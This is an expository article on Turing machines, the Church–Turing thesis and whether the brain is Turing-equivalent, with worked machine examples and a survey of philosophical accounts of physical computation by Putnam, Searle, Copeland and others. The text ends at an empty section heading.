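# Turing equivalence and whether the brain can be mapped onto a Turing machine

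## Turing machines, finite automata and the Church–Turing thesis

A Turing machine is an abstract calculating device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a finite list of rules. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), and it is still the standard mathematical definition of computation. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine could perform any calculation that a present-day computer performs. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have long argued over whether a similar claim is true of the brain.

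The question of whether the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine can mean any of three things. The simulation question is whether a Turing machine could reproduce what a brain does, exactly or to any chosen accuracy. The universality question is whether a brain could carry out the computation of any Turing machine. The implementation question is whether the brain works by going through the states of some computation. Answering yes to one does not imply answering yes to the others, since a computer can simulate a storm, for instance, but few people think that the storm is computing anything.

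### The parts of the machine

The tape of a Turing machine consists of squares in a row, and each square holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head stands over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states, and a state is only a label that settles which rules apply. The rule table gives, for each internal state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the state that comes next. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a machine has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state, and a function

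δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

which is the rule table in mathematical dress (L and R stand for left and right). Most modern versions add a halting state, in which the machine stops.

*The Myth of the Turing Machine* (Eliasmith, 2002) gives the example of a small Turing machine that adds two numbers. It has four working states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each number is written on the tape as a block of that many 1s, and a 0 marks both a blank square and the gap between the numbers.

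| State | Scanned symbol is 0 | Scanned symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move right, go to state 2 | write 1, move right, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | write 0, move left, go to state 3 | write 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | write 0, move left, stay in state 3 | write 0, move left, go to state 4 |
| 4 | write 0, move right, halt | write 1, move left, stay in state 4 |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost 1 of the string 1 0 1. The letters A to E label the five squares it visits.

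| Steps taken | A B C D E | Head on | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 | B | 1 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 | C | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 | D | 2 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 1 0 | E | 2 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 0 | D | 3 |
| 5 | 0 1 1 0 0 | C | 4 |
| 6 | 0 1 1 0 0 | B | 4 |
| 7 | 0 1 1 0 0 | A | 4 |
| 8 | 0 1 1 0 0 | B | halt |

The machine writes a 1 in the gap between the two blocks, which leaves one 1 too many. It then moves to the far end, erases the last 1 and returns to the start, leaving two 1s.

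Each row of this second table is a configuration, which consists of the machine's internal state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head at one moment. Turing called this a "complete configuration". The configuration and the rule table together determine the next configuration, regardless of the machine's earlier history. The same eight rules add any two numbers, though larger numbers use more tape and take more steps. For blocks of length m and n the machine takes 2(m + n) + 4 steps, so 2 + 3 takes 14 steps and 2,000 + 3,000 takes 10,004.

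### Unbounded memory and finite automata

A Turing machine holds only a finite amount of information at any moment, although textbooks usually call its tape infinite. The tape starts out blank except for a finite input, and each step changes at most one square, so after any number of steps only finitely many squares are non-blank. The whole configuration can therefore be written as a finite string. It would make no mathematical difference if the machine began with a short tape and someone added a blank square whenever the head reached the end. The definition requires unbounded memory, meaning memory that is finite at every moment but can always be extended when the calculation needs more.

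The definition also sets no limit on time, so a function counts as computable if some machine eventually produces each of its values, however many steps that takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both idealisations are meant to ensure that no function counts as uncomputable merely because the paper or time ran out. As a result, some computable functions cannot be computed in practice, because doing so could take more memory than all the atoms in the universe would supply.

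A Turing machine without its extendable tape is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states and no other memory. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol, together with the current state, determines the next state. A finite automaton can still do useful work on inputs of any length. For example, it needs only two states to determine whether a string contains an odd or an even number of 1s, because it can switch state at every 1.

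But no finite automaton can check whether two blocks of 1s of any length, separated by a 0, are equally long. If an automaton has k states, at least two first blocks with different lengths from 1 to k + 1 must leave it in the same state, because there are more lengths than states. It will then give the same answer for both, whatever comes next, even when the second block matches only one of them. An automaton with more states can handle longer blocks, but it still fails when the blocks are long enough. A Turing machine with a small rule table can do the task for blocks of any length by going back and forth, crossing off one 1 from each block in turn.

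A Turing machine confined to a fixed stretch of tape is a finite automaton. With q states, k symbols and n squares, it has at most q × n × k^n configurations, each of which can be treated as a single state. The adder, limited to its five squares, has 4 × 5 × 2^5 = 640 working configurations. By the same reasoning, a laptop with fixed memory and no external storage is strictly a finite automaton, though it has too many states to list in practice.

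### The universal machine and the halting problem

The adder does only one job, but Turing showed how to build a single machine that can do the job of every other, which he called the universal computing machine. The first step is to write a rule table as a string of symbols. In Turing's code, the letter D followed by some number of As names a state, and D followed by some number of Cs names a symbol. If a bare D stands for 0 and DC for 1, the adder's first rule (in state 1, scanning 0, write 1, move right, go to state 2) becomes DADDCRDAA. Joining all eight rules with semicolons gives a description of the whole machine that can be written on a tape. Turing then replaced each letter with a digit, so every machine also has a number.

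A universal Turing machine takes such a description as input and does its work on the same tape. It reads the state and scanned symbol from the latest configuration of the machine it is imitating, then compares them letter by letter with the rules in the description until it finds a match. It copies out the configuration again with the change that the rule prescribes, and repeats the process. A fixed, finite rule table is enough for this because the steps involve only marking, comparing and copying. The imitated machine may have far more states than the universal one, because the imitated machine's states exist only as strings on the tape.

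Since rule tables can serve as inputs, we can define a halting function that takes any machine's rule table and any input, and has the value 1 if the machine eventually halts on that input and 0 if it does not. This function is well defined, but no Turing machine computes it. *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof. Suppose some machine did compute the function. We could then use it to build another machine, q, which takes the rule table of any machine p and first determines whether p would halt if given its own rule table as input. If p would halt, q loops forever; if not, q halts at once. When given its own rule table, q halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no machine can compute the halting function.

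Running the machine and waiting cannot show that it will never halt, because a machine that has not halted after a billion steps may halt at the next one. This problem arises because the tape is unbounded. If the adder, confined to its five squares, ran for more than 640 steps, it would have to repeat a configuration, and an observer would know that it would never halt.

Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor a proof that it is undecidable, though he is usually credited with the theorem. His machines were supposed to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number. He proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will go on printing digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem translates easily into the halting problem. The logician Stephen Kleene, who in 1941 had begun lecturing on machines that halt, according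 to Petzold's *Turing and the Halting Problem* (2007), stated the halting problem in a 1952 book. Martin Davis named it in print in 1958, as Hamkins and Nenu record.

### Turing's human clerk

Turing arrived at the rule table by studying how people calculate, rather than by studying machinery. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who carried out long calculations by rote, and Turing asked what such a person could possibly do during a calculation. He asked because he was working on the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") named in his paper's title. The problem was to find a step-by-step method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. To show that no such method exists, he had to know what every possible method would be like.

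Turing pictured the clerk writing symbols in the squares of an arithmetic book, and then replaced the page with a strip one square wide. He assumed that the clerk uses only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. A sequence of simple symbols can also replace an elaborate one. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a time. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number without ticking off the digits. When the clerk looks elsewhere, the new squares lie within some fixed distance of the old ones. Any complicated operation breaks down into simple ones that each change at most one symbol, in a square the clerk is looking at.

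Turing's remaining assumptions are that the clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind", and that the number of states of mind that "need be taken into account" is finite. He defended this limit much as he defended the limit on symbols, arguing that if there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so close together that the clerk would confuse them. He added that a clerk who seems to need a more complicated state of mind can write more on the paper instead.

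If a clerk has N relevant states of mind, uses k symbols (counting the blank as one), and sees a row of B squares at once, the clerk can face at most N × k^B different situations. With fifty states of mind, ten digits and a blank, and two squares in view, the maximum is 50 × 11² = 6,050. Each situation fixes one simple operation and one next state of mind, so a finite table listing these for every situation gives the rules for a machine that does the clerk's work. This machine scans B squares at once and may jump several squares in one move, but an ordinary Turing machine can imitate it by visiting the squares one at a time, recording their symbols in its internal state, and making each long jump as a series of one-square moves.

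Turing had a second version of the argument for readers who may object to letting a mechanical state stand in for a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reconstructs it. In this version, a clerk does one step at each sitting and then leaves a note with enough instructions to carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape completely determine the progress of the calculation, so the argument no longer needs states of mind. A "state of mind" in Turing's sense is therefore a stage in following a method. He assumed nothing about how many states a brain has, or whether it has discrete states at all.

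Critics have questioned several of these assumptions. Robin Gandy, Turing's doctoral student, thought that Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. For machines, at least, this does not affect what can be computed, since a Turing machine with a two-dimensional sheet computes nothing that an ordinary one cannot. Kurt Gödel objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so that its distinguishable states might increase towards infinity. This would be a serious objection to a theory of everything that mathematicians can discover, but it has much less force against an account of a clerk following instructions fixed in advance, because any new insight the clerk develops is not part of the method.

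### The thesis and its evidence

Logicians call a step-by-step method like the clerk's an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a method that consists of finitely many exact instructions and, if followed without mistakes, yields the result in a finite number of steps. A human being can carry it out, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper, and needs no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

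The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a step-by-step method. The reverse is easy to see, since a person could follow the machine's rule table by rote. The American logician Alonzo Church made an equivalent proposal in the same year as Turing, without mentioning machines.

Church's proposal supplies one of the two main pieces of evidence. He identified calculation by an effective method with two notions very different from Turing's machines: recursive functions, which are built up from simple arithmetical ones, and functions definable in the lambda calculus, a system of repeated substitution. Church and Kleene proved that these two notions define the same functions of positive integers, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly those functions. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others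 also proved equivalent. Giving the machine several tapes or allowing arbitrary choices between rules does not change the class of computable functions, and nobody has yet found a step-by-step method for computing a function outside it.

This agreement is impressive but not conclusive. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error common to all the definitions. A narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, provides a loose precedent for such an error. In the 1920s one could hope that this class contained every function that people can calculate by rule, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described such a function that lies outside it.

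Turing's analysis of the clerk is the other piece of evidence, and the better one, because it explains why the definitions should agree. A person who works by rule can perform only certain simple operations, and the machine can perform them too. This analysis persuaded Gödel, who had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Still, it is a proof only for someone who accepts its premises about the clerk, and Turing thought that all arguments for the thesis must rest on appeals to intuition. More recently, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of the thesis from axioms about computation, but one can question whether the axioms capture everything a person could do by rule, much as one can question Turing's premises.

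This evidence is strong, but it concerns only what a person can calculate by following rules, because that is what Church, Turing and the others were defining. It does not extend to other human abilities, to brain tissue or to every possible mechanism. The philosopher John Searle once thought it followed trivially from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, read the agreement among the definitions as a discovery about the most general kinds of machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects both inferences.

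Little of Turing's argument carries over to physical systems such as the brain, because its premises are limits on someone who reads written symbols: a finite alphabet, a few squares in view, and a finite number of stages in the method. Neurons and chemical reactions do not read symbols from squares, so any similar limits on them would have to come from physics and biology. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that physical systems can compute nothing beyond what a Turing machine can compute, and it requires its own evidence. The halting theorem likewise shows only that no Turing machine can compute the halting function, and leaves open whether another kind of device could.

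## What it would mean for a brain to be Turing-equivalent

Two models of computation are equivalent when each can simulate the other. Computer scientists use this relation to compare formal systems, such as programming languages, with Turing machines. People who say that the brain is Turing-equivalent often mean something looser. The terms also took time to become exact. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová note in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) that Turing constructed a universal machine without formally defining Turing-completeness.

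### Simulation in both directions

One machine simulates another if it gives the same output for every input, once a fixed code has translated between the two machines' symbols. Boker and Dershowitz (2005), in *Comparing Computational Power*, write this as an equation. Suppose that machine B computes a function g, and that an encoding ρ turns each of B's inputs into an input for machine A, never giving two inputs the same code. Machine A simulates this work if it computes some function f such that

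g = ρ⁻¹ ∘ f ∘ ρ

The right-hand side means encoding the input, applying f, and then decoding the result. For example, a pocket calculator adds 2 and 3 as decimal numerals, while the Turing machine in the previous section adds blocks of 1s. The encoding turns the calculator's input into 110111, the Turing machine leaves 11111 on its tape, and decoding gives 5. The Turing machine therefore simulates the calculator's addition, although the numerals 2, 3 and 5 never appear on its tape.

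Grabmayer (2025), in *Comparing the Computational Power of Models of Computation*, defines Turing-completeness and Turing-equivalence as properties of a model of computation, which is a whole class of machines, such as all Turing machines or all programs in one language. A model is Turing-complete if every Turing machine has a counterpart in the model that simulates it. It is Turing-equivalent if, in addition, every machine in the model has a Turing machine that simulates it. In both cases, the simulating machine must also give no output where the original gives none.

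Either direction can hold without the other. A Turing machine can simulate any finite automaton, but finite automata are not Turing-complete because none can check whether two blocks of 1s of arbitrary length are equally long. Conversely, an ordinary computer with unbounded memory and a hypothetical device that determines whether any given Turing machine halts on a given input would be Turing-complete, but no Turing machine could simulate it. Boker and Dershowitz proved that no encoding makes Turing machines equivalent to a model that computes everything they do and more.

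### Applying the definitions to a physical object

The code between two systems must not do the computing itself. Suppose an encoder compares two blocks of 1s and writes a 1 in front if they are equal and a 0 if they are not. A device that merely repeated its first input symbol would then seem to solve a problem that no finite automaton can solve. To prevent this, Cotler and colleagues require the encoder and decoder to be computationally simpler than the computation attributed to the physical system.

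Cotler and colleagues applied this condition to Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, but only through a long chain of translations, and earlier proofs did not include a measure of how much computation the translations required. They showed that the time needed to encode and decode grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the material, which is far too little for the translations to be doing the universal computation themselves.

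Other definitions are less strict. Grabmayer requires only that the code be computable in an informal sense. Boker and Dershowitz call this informal approach too vague in a later passage quoted in *Regularity Preserving but not Reflecting Encodings* (2015). They add that even a Turing-computable code may give a weaker model extra power, as the block-comparing encoder does. This matters for the brain because a brain with a fixed memory would be one of the weaker models.

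Brains also have quantities that seem to vary continuously, whereas a Turing machine's configurations are discrete. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) defines simulation for continuous systems by specifying an encoder, a decoder and a permitted slowdown. It notes that earlier work had no precise definition of a "reasonable" encoding. According to *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, researchers have proposed many definitions of universality for systems that change over time, and which systems count as universal depends on the definition. So anyone who calls a brain Turing-complete should say which definition they mean.

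Anyone who claims that the brain is Turing-equivalent should also specify an idealisation about memory. The definitions assume infinitely many possible inputs and unbounded memory, and no object with a fixed number of parts has either. Rescorla (2015) points out in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that the same caveat applies to personal computers. An engineer who calls a laptop Turing-complete means that it would be if someone kept adding memory and it never broke down. This idealisation is modest because it is clear what to add and the processor can stay as it is.

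It is less clear what to add to a brain. The pseudonymous essayist niplav (2024) argues that a person considered as a closed system is only a finite automaton, and finds that defenders of the stronger claim often resort to a person with pen, paper and enough time. The physicist David Deutsch, in an interview that niplav quotes, calls brains "Turing-complete bits of hardware" and says their only hardware limits are speed and memory, which outside devices can extend. Deutsch at least states the idealisation, but his claim is then about a brain with such devices added.

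Another mismatch is that the definitions describe classes of machines, while a brain is a single object. One could say that for every computable function, some possible arrangement of neurons would compute it. The neuroscientist Romain Brette replies in *What is computational neuroscience?* that the same is true of atoms. Brette argues that to count as a computer, a device must also have a way to adjust itself to compute a particular function, ordinarily by accepting a program. A person meets this condition, since anyone who can read the adder's eight rules can carry them out.

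niplav doubts that this separates people from other living things. If someone arranged exactly the right stimuli, a tulip might grow in the right directions and knock over the right objects to execute any program, and a person also needs special circumstances, including unlimited paper. For niplav the difference is one of degree. The condition on encoders suggests a better answer. Whoever arranged the tulip's stimuli would probably have to work out what it should do at each step, and would then be doing the computation. A person with a rule table works out the next step unaided.

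### Three separate questions

Turing-equivalence bears on only two of the three questions about the brain. The universality question is whether the brain is Turing-complete. The simulation question includes the other half of equivalence, whether a Turing machine can compute every function a brain can, but it is broader because it concerns everything a brain does, including activity that may not amount to computing a function. The implementation question is about how the brain itself works, which the definition of Turing-equivalence doesn't cover.

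The earlier example of a storm shows that simulation does not imply implementation. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, similarly uses a hurricane to argue that a computer model of the mind would not by itself show that computationalism, the view that the mind is a digital computer, is true. Müller even doubts that a digital computer can strictly model a hurricane, since a hurricane does not have discrete states. The simulation question allows for this by requiring only an approximation, to any chosen degree of accuracy. Müller also mentions that minds might be a special case, in which modelling a mind produces one, but that would need a separate argument.

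A system can implement an algorithm without being universal. A pocket calculator's circuits carry out the steps of a method for computing sums, but nobody can give it a rule table for checking spelling. A forum post, *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, proposes that the brain is similar. It gives the example of a mechanical adder, which runs the algorithm for binary addition although it makes no sense to ask which part is hardware and which is software. If this is right, the answer to the implementation question could be yes even if brains had nothing like a stored program.

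Universality does not settle the implementation question either. A person who works through the adder's table passes through its four states in order, but this does not mean that the person's neurons work by that table. An hour later the same person, with the same neurons, could work through a table for multiplication. Müller draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with one. The person follows the adder's rules, whereas neurons could at most act in accordance with rules, and those rules would differ from the adder's.

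Universality also does not imply that a Turing machine could simulate the brain. Suppose that some uncomputable process in the brain affected the choice of words in conversation. A person with such a brain could still follow a rule table with pencil and paper. The ability to execute programs is therefore no evidence that a program could reproduce a person.

### Grades of equivalence

Two systems can produce the same outputs and differ in nearly everything else. For example, a second Turing machine for adding blocks of 1s erases the first 1, moves right to the gap between the blocks, writes a 1 there and halts. This leaves the correct number of 1s, as the earlier adder does, but the new machine never visits the far end of the second block. It takes m + 1 steps when the first block has length m, so it adds 2,000 and 3,000 in 2,001 steps, while the earlier machine takes 10,004.

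The two adders are equivalent in that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but not by a stricter standard that requires the same sequence of steps. A universal Turing machine that imitates the first adder meets the stricter standard because it writes out each of the adder's configurations in turn. However, it needs many steps to produce each configuration, so it takes longer than the adder. An electronic calculator could give the same outputs much faster, using a different architecture with no head or tape.

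Turing-equivalence is defined only by matching outputs. Boker and Dershowitz compare models by the functions they compute, setting aside the steps and resources involved. A proof that brains were Turing-equivalent would therefore reveal nothing about how brains work or how fast they could run a given program, which is one reason Eliasmith considers such equivalence unhelpful for explaining the mind.

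Two AI researchers recently disagreed about general intelligence, partly over the resources it would require. Yann LeCun argued in a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human abilities are specialised. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that brains and AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis repeated the claim about the brain and added that every finite system must specialise to some degree. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, responds that it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing-complete. It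 argues that even if they were, people with finite time, memory and attention could handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

These positions are closer than they sound, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun is describing what it can do with limited amounts of both. Hassabis's version has a further gap, because Turing-completeness guarantees only that a machine can run any program someone gives it, not that it has a good method for learning the program from data.

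### Fodor, Pinker and nine meanings of "computational"

A well-known exchange shows how easily people confuse these senses. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker defended the computational theory of mind and explained that the same program can run on vacuum tubes, transistors or even well-trained pigeons. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had done much to develop the theory, attacked Pinker's version in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). According to Wilson's *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* (2004), Fodor's particular target was the attempt to combine computational psychology with evolutionary theory.

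Fodor argued that computation cannot account for abduction, or inference to the best explanation. People seem able to pick out whatever is relevant from everything they believe, while a classical computer applies rules to the symbols immediately before it. In one of Fodor's examples, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow upsets a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, although it has the same internal structure in both cases.

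Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, answered that even a very simple program could check the wind before sailing and skip the check before driving. His larger complaint was that Fodor had changed the meaning of "computation". In different passages, Fodor took the computational theory of mind to be that the mind has the architecture of a Turing machine, that minds are "input-output equivalent" to Turing machines, or that mental processes operate on sentence-like representations. In a minimal version, the theory was only that the effect of a mental representation depends on some fact about its syntax, meaning the identity and arrangement of its symbols.

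Pinker rejected the first two as descriptions of anyone's theory. Nobody believes that human memory is a tape divided into squares. He called Turing-equivalence a red herring, because Turing machines can generate vastly more languages than the possible human ones, and children could not learn a language if all of them were candidates. This is a good reason not to use Turing-equivalence as a theory of the language faculty, but it doesn't bear on the universality question, since an adult with pencil and paper could follow rules that generate a language no child could acquire.

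Pinker's own definition was much broader. Under it, a system is computational if patterns of matter in it represent knowledge and goals and cause one another in ways that mirror logic, statistics or the laws of cause and effect. This includes analogue and parallel systems. To show that such systems might handle abduction, Pinker pointed to constraint networks, in which many simple units stand for possible facts. Compatible units strengthen each other and conflicting units weaken each other until the network settles into a consistent state.

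But Pinker also accepted that a Turing machine could be programmed to imitate networks with continuous values, to any chosen precision. So if a constraint network can perform abduction, a Turing machine probably can too, though perhaps hopelessly slowly. Pinker's answer is therefore about architecture and speed, and he noted in a footnote that Fodor's objection may be as well. He could not tell whether Fodor meant that no Turing machine could compute what people do, or only that none could do it as quickly and efficiently as people do. Only the first claim would mean that human abilities exceed those of Turing machines.

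Müller counted nine definitions of "computational" in the exchange and judged most of them obviously too narrow or too broad. Three describe architecture, ranging from literally being a Turing machine with a tape to having some serial, discrete and local processor. Three others concern syntax, one is Pinker's definition in terms of representations, and one is the loose idea that cognition resembles "some kind" of computer. The ninth is Turing-equivalence. The other eight mostly concern how the mind works, so evidence about which functions a mind can compute would do little to decide between them.

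### The popular argument, premise by premise

Many people use a short argument from physics to conclude that brains and computers are equivalent. *Brain computer confusion* (2021), a blog post that criticises the argument, sets it out in steps. The first step is that anything we can write equations for is computable. We can write equations for the interactions of molecules, and everything consists of molecules, so a computer could in principle simulate a brain. A brain can also simulate a Turing machine. Brains and computers must therefore be equivalent, and the universe must be a computer too.

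The first premise is relevant to the simulation question, but it is false as stated. The halting function is easy to define, but no Turing machine computes it. The argument needs the narrower premise that a Turing machine can compute solutions to the equations of physics, at least to any chosen accuracy.

The blog post's main objection is to the second premise, which also concerns simulation. It argues that physicists' equations for molecules leave out details, that a full quantum description would need infinite information, and that there might not even be a finite set of equations that describes reality completely. These points count against an exact simulation. But the post grants that any finite approximation we can think of seems computable, and an approximation may be all that the simulation question requires. If so, it matters how closely a simulation must follow the molecules to reproduce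 what the brain does, which the argument does not address.

The premise that everything consists of molecules implies only that the brain follows the same physics as other matter. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul would reject the premise, or would say that a simulated brain leaves out the mind. Everyone else can accept it, but it doesn't help settle questions about universality or implementation.

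The remaining premise, that a brain can simulate a Turing machine, answers the universality question. It is plausible because a human clerk can carry out a rule table step by step. However, to do so without limit, the clerk needs an endless supply of paper, and the earlier premises were about a brain alone. This gap is easy to fix, because if a Turing machine can simulate the brain, it can also keep a record of what is on the paper.

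With these repairs, the argument supports the conclusion that if the relevant physics is computable, a person with unlimited paper and time can compute the same functions as a Turing machine. This is Turing-equivalence in the exact sense, but it is weaker than the claim that the brain is a computer. The blog post illustrates the difference by replacing "computer" with "abacus". A sufficiently large abacus could in principle compute anything computable, so the same reasoning would prove that the brain is just an abacus.

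The parody works against the claim about what the brain is. It works less well against the claim about outputs, because it is not absurd to say that someone with an enormous abacus and the right instructions could compute whatever a brain can. The inference that the universe is a computer has the same flaw, since the premises show at most that a computer could simulate the universe. To conclude that a brain, or anything else, is itself computing, the argument would also need a premise about what makes a physical process a computation.

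## When a physical system counts as carrying out a computation

A Turing machine is defined by its symbols, states and rules, without reference to voltages, cells or other physical things. To find out whether a brain implements a Turing machine, we need a condition that connects the machine's abstract states to the brain's physical states. Philosophers have proposed several such conditions. A rock can meet the weakest, while the stricter ones exclude most natural objects.

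### The simple mapping account

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave one of the earliest and most influential accounts in the 1960s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the "simple mapping account". On this account, an object implements a computation if its physical states can be sorted into groups, and each group assigned to a computational state, so that the transitions match. If the computation goes from state P to state Q, then whenever the object is in the group for P, it must go next into the group for Q. Grouping the states, or coarse-graining, is usually necessary because a physical object can be in uncountably many states, far more than a Turing machine or finite automaton has.

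Engineers group physical states in ordinary computers too. Voltages close enough to one set value count as one digit, voltages close enough to another count as the other digit, and voltages far from both count as neither (Piccinini 2007, *Computing Mechanisms*).

The simple mapping account, however, allows any grouping of physical states. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and then T + 3. If we label T and T + 2 as 0, and T + 1 and T + 3 as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A two-state automaton that switches state at every step goes through the same sequence, so on this account the rock implements the automaton.

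### Putnam's proof and Searle's wall

Putnam later turned against the computational view of the mind. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he generalised this kind of example, arguing that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof, which runs roughly as follows.

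1. Choose any open system, such as a rock, and any stretch of time, such as 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason was that gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object.
3. Divide the time into seven intervals of one minute. Let s1 be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Because of step 2, no state belongs to two of these sets.
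4. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
5. Define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Assign a to A and b to B.

The rock now goes through abababa, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind, because an automaton without inputs can follow only one sequence from a given starting state. We can write out that sequence first and then label each minute of the rock's history to match.

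Putnam argued that any system with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with inputs and outputs that has that behaviour. He did not claim that a rock implements such automata, since a rock does not respond to inputs in the right way. Chalmers illustrates how odd Putnam's conclusion would be with two machines that always output zero. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether its input is a prime number. By Putnam's reasoning, anything that implements the simple machine would also implement the prime-tester.

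If the argument is sound, a brain and a rock both implement every finite automaton without inputs, so we would learn nothing about the brain from the fact that it implements one.

Searle reached a similar conclusion, in less detail, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

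Searle argued that computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets physical states. On his account, a carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces, whereas a computer is anything to whose states someone can assign 0s and 1s. We can therefore discover that hearts pump blood, but not that the brain is a digital computer. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation would probably stop a wall from counting as a computer, but he thought someone would still have to assign the computational states.

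Searle claims both that everything implements every program and that computation depends on an observer. The replies to Putnam mainly address the first claim, although they also weaken the second.

### Inputs that never arrive

The philosopher Jack Copeland reconstructed the argument about the wall to find its flaw. In *What is computation?* (1996), he held that to compute is to execute an algorithm, and that the difficulty is separating standard from nonstandard ways of matching an algorithm to an object. Scheutz describes the reconstruction in *Do Walls Compute After All?* Someone runs WordStar on a real computer and records the contents of its registers, or small memory units, at each step, then pairs every recorded step with whatever state the wall was in during a corresponding interval. The real computer did all the computing, and the labels give no information about what the wall will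 do next.

Copeland proposed two necessary conditions to prevent this. Nobody may construct the labels to fit a computation that has already taken place. The match must also support counterfactuals, which are claims about what the system would have done in other circumstances, such as with a different input.

The warming rock fails the counterfactual condition because being at temperature T does not reliably lead to being at T + 1. If the rock were at T in the evening, it would probably cool.

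A circuit in noctuid moths, discussed in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022), is a much better example of a physical system that computes. The moth's ear turns sound into neural spikes, which become more frequent as the sound gets louder. When a hunting bat is far away and its calls are faint, the moth steers away from the source. When the calls are loud, the moth makes quick, erratic movements, such as closing its wings completely. We can treat this as a small automaton with two inputs, faint and loud, and two outputs, steering and evading. On an evening when only faint calls reach the moth, a loud call would still have made it evade. An experimenter could test this by playing recorded calls at different volumes.

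Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, defends the simple mapping account against this condition. He argues that no physical device fully supports the counterfactuals of a Turing machine, because every device runs out of storage or time on long enough inputs. A six-digit pocket calculator, for example, cannot add 1,000,000 to itself. Schweizer sees no principled way to decide how many inputs a device must handle if it need not handle them all. He concludes that computational descriptions are conventions we adopt when they are useful. Describing a desktop computer this way helps us predict what it will do, but describing a stone this way is of little use.

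We can say in advance which sums the calculator will get right, because it fails where its digits run out, whereas the labels on the wall don't predict the wall's response to even one new input. The two differ in this way even though no exact number of inputs separates computers from everything else.

Schweizer also runs a small Turing machine by hand as an example, writing out the tape after each step. He argues that the rows of symbols implement the computation even though no row causes the next. However, the person writing the rows reads each one to work out the next, and would have written something else if the earlier row had been different. The person and the page together therefore meet the counterfactual condition. The page alone is better described as a record of a computation.

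Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects on different grounds. Suppose a robot experiences red because of the program it runs, and it keeps looking at the same red square. An engineer deletes the unused branches of the program one by one, until the robot only steps through a fixed sequence. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting instructions the robot never used could change its experience. This is a serious objection to the theory that running the right program is enough for experience. But it does not show that inputs a system never receives are irrelevant to which program it implements, because the altered robot can no longer respond to a green square as the original would have.

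Scheutz challenged Copeland more directly, arguing that his two conditions are too weak. He treated the physical conditions at an ordinary object's boundary as its inputs and its interior as its internal state. He then constructed labels and argued that, under them, the object meets both of Copeland's conditions and still implements any finite automaton. He concluded that an adequate account of implementation was still missing.

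### Causes and separate parts

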